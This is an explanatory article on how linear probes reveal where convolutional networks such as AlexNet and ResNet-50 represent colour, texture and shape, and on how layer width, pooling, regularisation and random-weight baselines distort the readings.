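# Where convolutional networks represent colour, texture and shape, and whether easy features are shallow ones

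## What are colour, texture and shape to a convolutional network, and why look for them layer by layer?

A convolutional neural network is an image classifier that processes a picture in successive layers. Each layer computes a set of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a category such as "tabby cat". To find out what the layers in between contain, researchers train simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict a chosen property of the picture from one layer's activations. Much of this work concerns the colour, texture and shape of the object in the picture.

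The layer at which a probe first succeeds may indicate how much computation a property needs. If colour turns up at the first layer and shape at the fifth, for example, shape would be the more complicated property. Whether that inference holds depends on what the layers do and on what the experimenters meant by "shape", and both are less straightforward than the everyday words suggest.

### Convolution, pooling and the receptive field

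A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a kernel, across these grids. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, and the sums form a new grid called a feature map. The kernel keeps the same weights everywhere, so one that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the picture. A layer has many kernels and produces one map, or channel, for each. Every kernel spans all the channels below it, so a first-layer kernel can detect differences between colours as well as differences between neighbouring positions.

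The sums then go through a nonlinearity, which in the networks discussed here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinearity, depth would add nothing, because any series of linear operations is equivalent to a single linear operation. Some convolutional layers are followed by a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Kernels and pooling windows may move several cells at a time (the stride), which makes the output grid coarser than the input.

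As layers pile up, each unit depends on a larger patch of the original image, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from the window sizes k and the strides s alone:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

In words, each layer adds its window size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers beneath it. AlexNet, the older of the two networks that supply most of the evidence, makes a convenient example. Its first kernel is 11 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels at a time, so a first-layer unit depends on 11 pixels. The pooling windows that come next are 3 cells wide, and the cells lie 4 pixels apart, which adds 2 × 4 = 8 and gives 19. Pooling with a stride of 2 doubles the spacing to 8 pixels. The 5-wide kernel of the second convolution therefore adds 4 × 8 = 32, for a total of 51. The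 rest follows in the same way, with window sizes and strides from PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* and an input image 224 pixels wide:

| AlexNet layer | Window | Stride | Output grid | Channels | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 55 × 55 | 64 | 11 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 27 × 27 | 64 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 27 × 27 | 192 | 51 |
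| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 × 13 | 192 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 × 13 | 384 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 13 × 13 | 256 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 13 × 13 | 256 | 163 |
| Pooling 3 ("pool3") | 3 | 2 | 6 × 6 | 256 | 195 |

These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field can influence the unit through more paths, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the influence has a Gaussian profile and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. But the limit applies to each unit separately. A probe that reads a whole layer may detect a property that no single unit covers, by combining units from every part of the image.

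### AlexNet and ResNet-50

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The convolutional part ends at pool3, which outputs 256 maps of 6 × 6 cells, or 9,216 numbers. The next two layers, fc6 and fc7, are fully connected. Each of their units has its own weight for every number in the layer below, so these layers have no grid and no explicit record of position. A final layer scores the categories.

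In the standard version, fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each, as listed in Debian's *alexnet.py*. The best-known probing study, *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), used only 29 units per layer for one set of images and 95 for another, because its tasks had few categories. Reducing 9,216 numbers to 29 is drastic, and may partly explain any apparent fading of a feature between pool3 and fc7.

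ResNet-50 was designed to address a problem with training deep networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, although the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and used its extra layers to pass their input through unchanged. They introduced the residual block, which computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its input x, so that the output is F(x) + x. When the correction is zero, the output equals the input.

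The network starts with one convolution and a pooling layer, followed by 16 residual blocks of three convolutions each, in four groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. From group to group, the grid shrinks from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. Where studies refer to five stages, the first is the opening convolution. Global average pooling then replaces each of the 2,048 final maps with its mean. In probing studies, "pre-pool" and "post-pool" refer to the activations before and after this step. The difference matters especially for shape, because averaging removes information about where things were in the image. The receptive field is not a constraint by this point, since Araujo and colleagues put it at 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image.

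The shortcuts in ResNet-50 make a layer's depth harder to interpret. A value at pool3 in AlexNet has gone through exactly five convolutions, but in ResNet-50 the first stage may have computed part of what a probe finds in the last stage, and the later blocks carried it along. A layer's position therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of steps that produced its contents.

### Three words with several meanings

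Colour is the easiest of the three to define. Most studies treat it as a label, such as red or blue, but *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* treats it as a set of directions in colour space. It reports that the colour-responsive units in AlexNet's first layer had learned linear features broadly tuned to two of these directions. Tuning like this is expected, because the layer's kernels can subtract one colour channel from another.

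Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, a wall of bottles is a texture but a single bottle is not. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a broader definition that includes animal fur, small repeating units and noise on the surface of an image, such as fog and motion blur. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) uses the categories of the Describable Textures Dataset, so the dataset's labels determine what counts as a texture.

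The definitions differ most for shape. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, mean the flat silhouette of an object, whatever its class. Geirhos and colleagues mean all the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. When a cat faces the camera, its silhouette includes the ears but not the eyes or the line where a foreleg crosses the chest. The broader definition includes all of these. In a third kind of experiment, the shape is a large letter made of small letters, which has no continuous outline and exists only in the arrangement of the separate pieces. A network could represent one of these kinds of shape in its early layers but not another, so whether "shape appears late" is true would depend on the images used in the experiment.

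Another approach defines a feature by the image change that removes it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) defines local shape as what shuffling a grid of image patches removes, texture as what a smoothing filter removes, and colour as what greyscale conversion removes. Measured this way, 88.0% of ImageNet classes depend more on local shape than on texture. The title contradicts that of Geirhos and colleagues, and the disagreement probably comes at least partly from the two papers' different ideas of shape.

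### Trifeature, Navon and cue-conflict images

These questions are hard to answer with photographs because colour, texture and shape are correlated in them. Bananas, for example, are both yellow and curved. Experimenters therefore build images in which they can vary each feature separately.

Hermann and Lampinen made the Trifeature set for this purpose. Every image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and there are 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images. They drew each shape within a square of 128 × 128 pixels, rotated it by up to 45 degrees in either direction and put it at a random place in the 224-pixel image. They filled the shape with a texture, which they rotated independently. A viewer could tell the textures apart from a patch no larger than 10 × 10 pixels. For their basic experiments, they trained each network on seven values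 of each feature and tested it on images with unfamiliar values of the features it was supposed to ignore. For example, a network trained to name the colours of squares and circles might be tested on triangles.

In AlexNet, a 10-pixel patch of texture fits inside a single first-layer kernel. The 128-pixel square is wider than the receptive field of any unit before the fourth convolution, and when rotated by 45 degrees it spans about 181 pixels, which only pool3 can cover. Texture in these images is local by construction and shape is spread out, so if locality alone made a feature easy, texture should be the easier of the two.

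Navon figures are large letters made of small ones. The psychologist David Navon introduced them in the 1970s to study how people process a whole scene and its details, and found that people take in the large letter faster. The probing studies call the large letter the shape and the small letter the texture. Of the 26 × 26 possible pairings, Hermann and colleagues dropped those in which both letters were the same and drew the rest at five positions each, which gave 3,250 images. The set allows a fair comparison because shape and texture come from the same alphabet and differ only in scale, so neither is harder to identify in principle. However, the figures look nothing like natural images and have no colour label.

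Cue-conflict images are closer to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures in 16 everyday categories, using only pictures that all four networks in their study classified correctly. They combined the objects and textures by style transfer, an algorithm that renders the content of one picture in the style of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the resulting 1,280 images, 80 have shape and texture from the same category, and the other 1,200 have shape and texture from different categories.

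Hermann and colleagues give some reasons for caution with this set. People told to answer by texture got only 14.2% right, against 6.25% for guessing, so the texture labels may not correspond to anything a person would readily recognise. The style-transfer algorithm also relies on features from a network trained on ImageNet, so the test images are not independent of the networks under test. The shape labels seem more reliable. The same group trained BagNet-17, a network that classifies from patches 17 pixels wide and ignores how they are arranged. It did worse on shape than on texture with both the Navon and the cue-conflict images, which suggests that local detail is not enough to recognise either kind of shape.

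### The puzzle

For years, the usual account of convolutional networks was that early layers detect edges, middle layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and late layers combine the parts into whole objects such as cars. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis. It fits the fact that receptive fields grow with depth, and visualisations of late layers, which often highlight parts of objects, supported it.

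Other findings fitted badly with the idea that networks build up shapes layer by layer. Networks still recognised pictures after experimenters had destroyed the pictures' global structure, but did poorly on sketches, which have outlines and hardly any texture. A BagNet restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The cue-conflict images tested shape against texture directly, and of the answers that matched one or the other, ResNet-50 gave the shape in 22.1% and the texture in the rest, while human observers gave the shape in 95.9%.

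The two observations can both be right. An experiment on a network's answers shows which feature decided them, but not what else the layers represented, and Islam and colleagues criticise the earlier work for this. The network might represent shape throughout its layers, but other features might outweigh it in the final decision. Or it might never represent shape at all. Telling these cases apart requires examining the layers themselves.

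Looking layer by layer also shows how the form of information changes with depth. Each layer of AlexNet computes its activations only from those of the layer before, so it cannot contain any information about the image that the earlier layer lacked. Any shape information in a later layer was therefore already present in the earlier ones, but it can change from a form that only an elaborate computation could extract to one that a simple probe can use. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews earlier studies consistent with this. They found that image categories become easier to separate linearly with depth, and that attempts to reconstruct the image recover photographic detail from shallow layers and progressively more invariant content from deep ones.

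This work has led to a short summary of the field, made up of three claims. The first restates the old hierarchy, saying that easy features, the ones a network picks up readily, can be read from the early layers. The second is that shape appears late. An obvious source is Islam and colleagues, who state that shape information is "largely encoded in the last few layers", although they also report a significant amount of it in the early ones. The third, that easy features suppress harder ones, goes back to Hermann and Lampinen, who found cases in which a network favoured an easy feature over a more reliable one and the harder feature became difficult to recover from the network's activations.

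## How does a linear probe read a feature, and what can distort the reading?

All three claims rest on the accuracy of linear probes. A probe's accuracy depends on what a layer contains, but also on the layer's size, the number of images and the probe's settings.

### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to the study of image networks and compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. The experimenter first freezes the network, so that its weights can no longer change, and passes a set of images through it. For each image, the experimenter records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, h. The probe computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities:

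p(class c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Here w_c holds the weights for class c, such as "triangle", b_c is the constant for that class, and the sum runs over all the classes. This model is called multinomial logistic regression. Fitting it means finding the weights and constants that minimise the average of −log p(correct class | h) over the training images. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

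The experimenter then tests the probe on new images and compares its accuracy with two baselines. The first is guessing, which gives 14.3% (1/7) for the seven shapes in a Trifeature training set and 4.3% (1/23) for the 23 letters in a Navon training set. The second is the accuracy of a probe on the same layer of an untrained network, which shows how well a probe can read the feature before the network has any training.

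Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the ImageNet categories, the same labels that the networks had learned. In ResNet-50, probe error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last. They pointed out that a probe could just as well predict other labels. Hermann and Lampinen trained probes to predict colour, texture and shape, regardless of which of the three the network had been trained to classify. The three features were always uncorrelated in the images used for these probes.

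### Information that a linear rule cannot reach

A linear probe can fail even when a layer contains all the information about a feature. The textbook case is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Anyone who has the two bits can work out their XOR. But suppose that a linear rule could do so, by answering 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. The four possible inputs would impose four conditions:

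| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the first and last conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two inequalities cannot both be true, so no such rule exists.

A single layer of ReLU units can make XOR readable by a linear probe. If one unit computes u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and another computes v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), then u − 2v equals the XOR of x₁ and x₂ for all four inputs.

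A linear rule on the raw bits can still get three of the four cases right. But when the four inputs are equally common, a fitted logistic probe performs at chance, because its loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, which gives both answers a probability of 50%. A probe can therefore be at chance even when another linear rule would do better.

The same problem arises with images of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, that run either horizontally or vertically. If the phase of the stripes is random, each pixel is white half the time, whichever way they run. Its average over many images is the same mid-grey for both orientations, so a logistic probe on the pixels again ends up with zero weights. The task is a form of XOR, because two pixels side by side match if the stripes are horizontal and differ if they are vertical. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*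 describes the equivalent effect in model neurons of the visual cortex. When the phase varies, a neuron's average response no longer depends on orientation, and the information remains only in statistics such as the covariances between neurons.

A convolutional layer can solve the problem with one 2 × 2 kernel whose weights are +1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row. Let white pixels be 1 and black pixels 0. On vertical stripes, the positive and negative terms cancel and the output is 0 everywhere. On horizontal stripes, the output is +2 wherever a white row lies above a black one and −2 in the next position down. These values alternate, so their average over the image is still about 0. The ReLU turns each −2 into 0, which raises the average to about 1. With only one weight, a probe on the pooled output can then tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones, whatever their phase.

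The rectification has to come before the averaging. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) explains the general reason. A filter's output shifts with the image, and a useful measure that stays the same when the image moves requires a nonlinearity followed by an average. Other nonlinearities, such as squaring, also work. *How the brain might work* (2017) shows that a sum of rectified units with different thresholds can reproduce squaring. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) builds its texture statistics in the same way, using oriented filters, a nonlinearity that discards the sign, and an average over the image.

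Other properties besides phase can vary while the feature of interest stays the same. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* also varies the spacing and contrast of the stripes, comparing them to the size and illumination of objects. Each extra source of variation may prevent a linear probe on the pixels from reading a feature, and the Trifeature images vary in both position and rotation.

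### Layer size, pooling and regularisation

In their ResNet-50 experiment, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image before fitting the probe, so the first probe had 256 inputs and the last had 2,048. The extra inputs might by themselves have lowered the error, but they probably explain little of the fall in error with depth. The error hardly changed at the first two places where the number of channels doubled (from 88% to 87%, and from 76% to 77%), but it fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024 channels each.

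The layers that Hermann and Lampinen probed differ much more in size:

| Probed layer | Activations per image | Probe parameters, Trifeature (7 classes) | Probe parameters, Navon (23 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet pool3 | 256 × 6 × 6 = 9,216 | 64,519 | 211,991 |
| AlexNet fc6 or fc7, as narrowed | 29 (Trifeature), 95 (Navon) | 210 | 2,208 |
| ResNet-50 pre-pool | 2,048 × 7 × 7 = 100,352 | 702,471 | 2,308,119 |
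| ResNet-50 post-pool | 2,048 | 14,343 | 47,127 |

The basic Trifeature training sets had 3,430 images. A probe on pool3 has 9,216 weights for each class, more than the number of images, so it can generally fit any labelling of those images perfectly, even a random one. Its accuracy on the training images is therefore not evidence that the layer represents a feature. Its accuracy on new images may also understate what the layer contains, because so few examples leave the weights poorly determined. A probe on 29 activations cannot memorise thousands of images, but it can use only the information left after the network compresses each image to 29 numbers.

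This narrowing may be why features become less decodable between pool3 and fc7. The untrained network supports this explanation, because decodability falls there too and learning cannot be the cause. An untrained fc6 computes 29 random weighted sums of the pool3 activations, and the ReLU sets about half of them to zero for a typical image. A reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper complained that they had not justified the narrowing, and they leave the effect of width to later work. Probing the standard 4,096 units, or 29 random combinations of the pool3 activations put through a ReLU, would help to separate the effect of width from that of depth.

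Early layers raise the opposite difficulty because they are very large. AlexNet's first convolution outputs 64 × 55 × 55 = 193,600 numbers per image, and some layers of Inception v3, another network that Alain and Bengio probed, output more than 400,000. For Inception, they kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations per layer, and acknowledged that this favoured layers with only about 4,000 activations. Their other solution was to average each channel over the image, which discards information about position.

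Averaging each channel over position can remove more shape information from early layers than from late ones. Suppose a large T and a large L are each made of nine small Hs. In an early layer, where a unit's receptive field covers only one small letter, the channel averages for the two pictures will be nearly the same, since both contain nine Hs. In a late layer, a single unit's receptive field may cover the whole arrangement, and the unit may respond to the T but not the L. That difference remains after averaging. A study that pools every layer could therefore find that shape appears late even if an unpooled probe could read it from the early layers. Leaving the early layers unpooled does not fully solve the problem, because the probe then has hundreds of thousands of weights to fit and may do badly on new images.

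Average pooling is linear, so any linear probe on the pooled activations is exactly equivalent to one on the unpooled activations that uses the same weights at every position. If a probe does better after average pooling, the pooling has made the probe easier to fit without making any new information linearly readable. Max pooling is nonlinear, so it can make the probe easier to fit and also make new information linearly readable.

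Regularisation can distort comparisons between features in the same layer. Experimenters often use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to stop a probe from fitting noise. A probe needs large weights to read a feature that changes the activations only slightly, so the penalty handicaps that feature more. The size of this change can vary considerably between features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small fully connected network that had learned to report a linear feature and a highly nonlinear one, both without error on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%. Some experimenters reduce a layer to its directions of greatest variance before fitting the probe, as *To See or To Please* (2026) did with 128 directions per layer in models that process both images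 and text. This step may remove a weak feature even if the network makes full use of it.

Hermann and Lampinen tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each probe and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, which avoids choosing the weight decay arbitrarily. Their description suggests that they used the same images to select the probe and to calculate its final score, which would make the accuracies slightly too high. This could matter for a feature only one percentage point above chance, but hardly matters for one tens of points above. They also normalised the images for the trained networks but not for the untrained ones, so the two sets of readings differ in more than the networks' weights.

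### Probes that do the work themselves

A probe with its own hidden layer would miss less, since it could compute the XOR of two bits or the orientation of stripes directly from the input. But its success would then reveal little about the layer under study. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* reports that researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some want the simplest possible probe, so that they can credit a success to the layer, while others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the layer. One of Hermann and Lampinen's reviewers asked for nonlinear probes. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, for example, linear classifiers failed to capture relationships between sets of texture images that a nonlinear measure detected. A linear probe is best understood as measuring V-information, which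 is the information that a restricted class of predictors, in this case linear rules, can extract.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns rather than from the representation it reads. They studied ELMo, a language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy on the real task only to 97.3%,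 but it let the probe memorise far more of the control labels, raising control accuracy to 92.8% and reducing selectivity to 4.5 points.

Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe there relied partly on word identity. For image networks too, a small difference in probe accuracy between two layers is weak evidence about which represents a feature better.

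The random labels must be assigned to items that recur, such as words. *To See or To Please* instead gave a random label to each of 1,000 examples, and its probes stayed near 50% on held-out examples in every layer. This was to be expected, since the label of one example carries no information about the label of another. Such a test can expose a mistake in the procedure but does not measure memorisation. For Trifeature, a closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would assign a random label from one to seven to each of the 343 combinations of shape, texture and colour in a training set, and test the probe on new images of the same combinations.

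Papers disagree about how to interpret control tasks. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) used them to check probes of a vision-language model, and took the low control accuracies, between 22.5% and 25.4% for spatial arrangement, as support for its method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the layer encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this reasoning. Its probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, although the paper's other tests had rated it the most selective of the probes compared. The paper considers whether this is because random labels do not guarantee that the layer lacks the relevant information. If the layer records which word is present, it already contains most of what the control task requires, so the probe is not solely responsible for a high control score.

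### How much data does the probe need?

Accuracy also fails to distinguish between layers when every probe does well. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), probes on an untrained network had a median accuracy of 65.3% across 164 properties. At the first checkpoint after training began, the median was already 99.8%, so accuracy could barely be used to rank properties, layers or later stages of training. Colour in the Trifeature images presents the same problem, since a probe can read it perfectly from pool3 of an untrained AlexNet.

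Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure instead how much effort a good accuracy takes. They imagine a sender who must transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first few labels without any compression. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels and use it to compress the next batch, refit it on everything sent up to that point, and so on. The total cost in bits is

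L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in batch i + 1 | their activations)

where K is the number of classes, t₁ is the size of the first batch, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe fitted to the first i batches gives to the correct labels. A feature that the probe can pick up from a few examples produces a short code. One that needs the whole dataset produces a long code, even if the final accuracy is the same.

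On the lowest layer of ELMo, Voita and Titov's codes took 173 kilobits for real parts of speech and 302 for the control task's random labels, even though their probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%). Accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the layer represented random labels better than grammar. Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment on parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% with random weights above the word embeddings, while the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits. All this evidence comes from language, but the calculation needs only activations and labels, so it would work for colour and shape too.

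### Random weights as a baseline

An untrained network is a demanding baseline because probes can perform well on its random layers. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training it. The error fell from 8% on the input to 2% on the random layers, mostly at the first ReLU. The stripes example suggests why. Random kernels are rarely symmetrical, so many of them respond differently to horizontal and vertical edges, and the ReLU and pooling turn that difference into one a linear probe can read.

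Random weights may also preserve the input better than trained ones do. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* tested this by reconstructing the patch of numbers that a convolution receives from the numbers that it outputs. The measure is the fraction of the patch's variance that a linear decoder recovers on held-out images:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches)

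In most of the nine ImageNet networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, R² fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last convolution wider than one cell. The experimenters then replaced each layer's weights with random ones and kept its input the same. Averaged over layers, the trained weights preserved less of the input than the random ones in 10 of 13 trained models, and AlexNet had the largest gap, at −0.103. Making the random units fire as rarely as the trained ones reproduced most of this gap, so AlexNet's sparse activity may cause much of the loss. A non-target feature could therefore become harder to read after training partly because the trained layers pass on less of everything.

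The same study supports the worry about layer width. How strongly a layer compresses its input predicted R² more consistently than its depth did. Compression was measured as the number of directions that hold 98% of the input's variance, divided by the number of output channels. Four ResNet-50 layers of identical dimensions had R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the input to the layer with 0.85 varied in the fewest directions. Across ResNet-50 as a whole, depth did not correlate significantly with R².

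These results concern all the variance in a layer's input, most of which may have nothing to do with colour, texture or shape. Where a layer compresses its input, wider nonlinear decoders recovered more of it, but some scored above zero even with shuffled targets, which is a sign of memorisation. The direction of the difference between trained and random weights depended less on decoder size, and was the same for the linear and the widest decoder in 18 of 20 comparisons.

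### Decodable does not mean used

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the feature. The experimenter chooses the labels and fits the probe's weights to them, and the network's next layer may not use the same combination of activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which are not convolutional, that had learned to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that corresponded to the objects, but altering those parts did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, altering them did change the answer, although probes could barely read the count there.

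## Which features can be read before training, and what does training change?

A linear probe can read colour, shape and texture from a convolutional network with random weights, even from its upper layers. Training the network to classify one of the three usually makes that feature easier to read and the other two harder. Hermann and Lampinen found both results using small sets of artificial images. Networks trained on larger and more varied sets can instead become better at representing properties unrelated to their task.

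### The same networks before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to classify Trifeature images by shape, texture or colour, and Navon figures by shape or texture. The feature a network is trained to classify is its target feature, and the others in the same images are non-target features. A feature is enhanced if it is more decodable than in the untrained network, and suppressed if it is less decodable.

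The Trifeature training set had 3,430 images, an average of ten for each combination of shape, texture and colour. In each of the 3,570 validation images, at least one non-target feature had a value held out of training. The experimenters repeated the procedure with five different choices of held-out values.

Training lasted 90 passes through the images, or about 4,800 weight updates, and the experimenters kept the weights from the pass with the highest validation accuracy. This rule may itself favour suppression. A network that responds to red in the same way for every shape will do better on unfamiliar shapes than one whose response varies with shape, so the rule tends to select weights from the pass where the network is least sensitive to the non-target features.

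The probes cover only upper layers (pool3, fc6 and fc7 in AlexNet, and pre-pool and post-pool in ResNet-50), so the results don't show how readable the features are in earlier layers.

### What random weights preserve

In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture, although texture in these images is far more local than shape. The order was the same in both architectures and in all three AlexNet layers. Probes decoded colour without error from pool3 and from ResNet-50. With the Navon figures, accuracy at pool3 was above 60% for both the large letter and the small ones, where chance was 4.3%. In ResNet-50, accuracy on these figures was about 25% before the average pooling and slightly lower after it. Accuracy for every feature fell from pool3 through AlexNet's fully connected layers, possibly because those layers are narrower.

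So much survives in a random network because images that differ at the input still differ after random layers. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that such networks preserve the distances between inputs well enough to allow recovery of the original data. A calculation for one layer shows how. Take two inputs of length 1 with an angle θ between them, so that their squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ. Pass both through a wide layer of random Gaussian weights and ReLUs, scaled so that it preserves length on average. The expected squared distance between the outputs is

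D² = 2 − (2/π) × [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

The layer shrinks the distances between inputs but keeps different inputs distinct. It preserves about 96% of the squared distance between inputs 10 degrees apart, 68% at 90 degrees and 50% at 180 degrees.

The same paper argues that random layers pull images of one class together, because they shrink distances most when the angle is small. The formula gives the opposite result, and *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019), a published reply, disputes the argument. Random layers preserve differences between images but do not sort them into classes. They also move the images closer together. Applying the formula five times, once for each convolution in AlexNet, reduces an angle of 90 degrees to about 43. This estimate is rough because convolutional layers reuse their weights across positions and AlexNet has pooling layers.

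To make a feature linearly readable, a layer needs many different nonlinear units as well as preserved distances, so that some weighted sum of the units comes close to the feature. The XOR example shows that preserving distances alone is not enough. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, for a broad class of smooth features, such a sum always exists if there are enough random nonlinear units. In their simulation, a random ReLU network transformed 256 random cosine waves determined by two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units. AlexNet's pool3 has 9,216 units, although images vary in many more than two ways.

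Colour does not even need the nonlinear units. Suppose an object of colour c covers a fraction a of an image whose background is a uniform colour g, where c and g are each a list of red, green and blue values. The average colour of the whole image then differs from the background by

a × (c − g)

The object's shape and texture can change a, the amount of colour in the image, but not the direction of c − g. Moving or rotating the object changes neither. A linear rule can score each candidate colour by how far the average colour has moved in that candidate's direction, and the correct colour always scores highest unless two colours lie in exactly the same direction from the background. A probe could therefore read colour from the pixels. Random kernels keep this information because each one weights red, green and blue differently, so each colour produces its own pattern of strong and weak channels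 wherever the object is.

Photographs are a similar case. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) fitted linear probes to ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet photographs that people have labelled with how each one differs from a typical picture of its category. The probes could decode from untrained networks, or even from the pixels, whether a picture was darker or brighter than usual.

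It is less clear why shape came before texture. The cells of pool3 are 32 pixels apart, so a 128-pixel shape spans about four of the six cells in each direction, and a probe might recognise a coarse silhouette from the pattern of active cells. It has to recognise texture from the relative strengths of the channels, which change when the texture rotates. The grid is probably not the whole explanation, though, because shape was still ahead of texture in ResNet-50 after average pooling, which averages over the grid. The choice of images may also have contributed, since almost any network would produce the same order if the ten outlines were very different and the ten patterns rather similar.

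### What training adds and removes

After training, the target feature was highly decodable from every layer that Hermann and Lampinen probed, and more decodable than in the untrained network unless decoding accuracy there was already 100%. Non-target features became less decodable than before training but stayed above chance. In AlexNet, they were most decodable at pool3 and became less so with each fully connected layer, as they had in the untrained network. Training also made the target more decodable and the other features less decodable in ResNet-50. The AlexNet results in the main paper and the ResNet-50 results in *Supplementary Material for "What shapes feature representations?"* are bar charts without printed values, so the direction of these changes is much clearer than their exact size.

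In a second analysis, Hermann and Lampinen compared whole layers. For each network, they calculated how differently the layer responded to every pair of images, then correlated these differences between networks. The correlation was 0.624 between two networks trained on shape, 0.408 between two trained on texture, and 0.619 between two untrained networks with different random weights. Networks trained on different features resembled untrained networks more than they resembled each other. Training on a feature therefore changes a layer in a way specific to that feature, but much of the initial structure remains.

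Probe accuracy can fail to show such changes when a feature is already as readable as the probe can measure before training, as colour is. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a probe read two hidden numbers equally accurately from random and trained networks of 1,024 units. But the two directions of greatest variance held about 25% of the variance in the random network and 99.6% in a network trained with strong weight decay to report the numbers, where the numbers accounted for nearly all of the activity.

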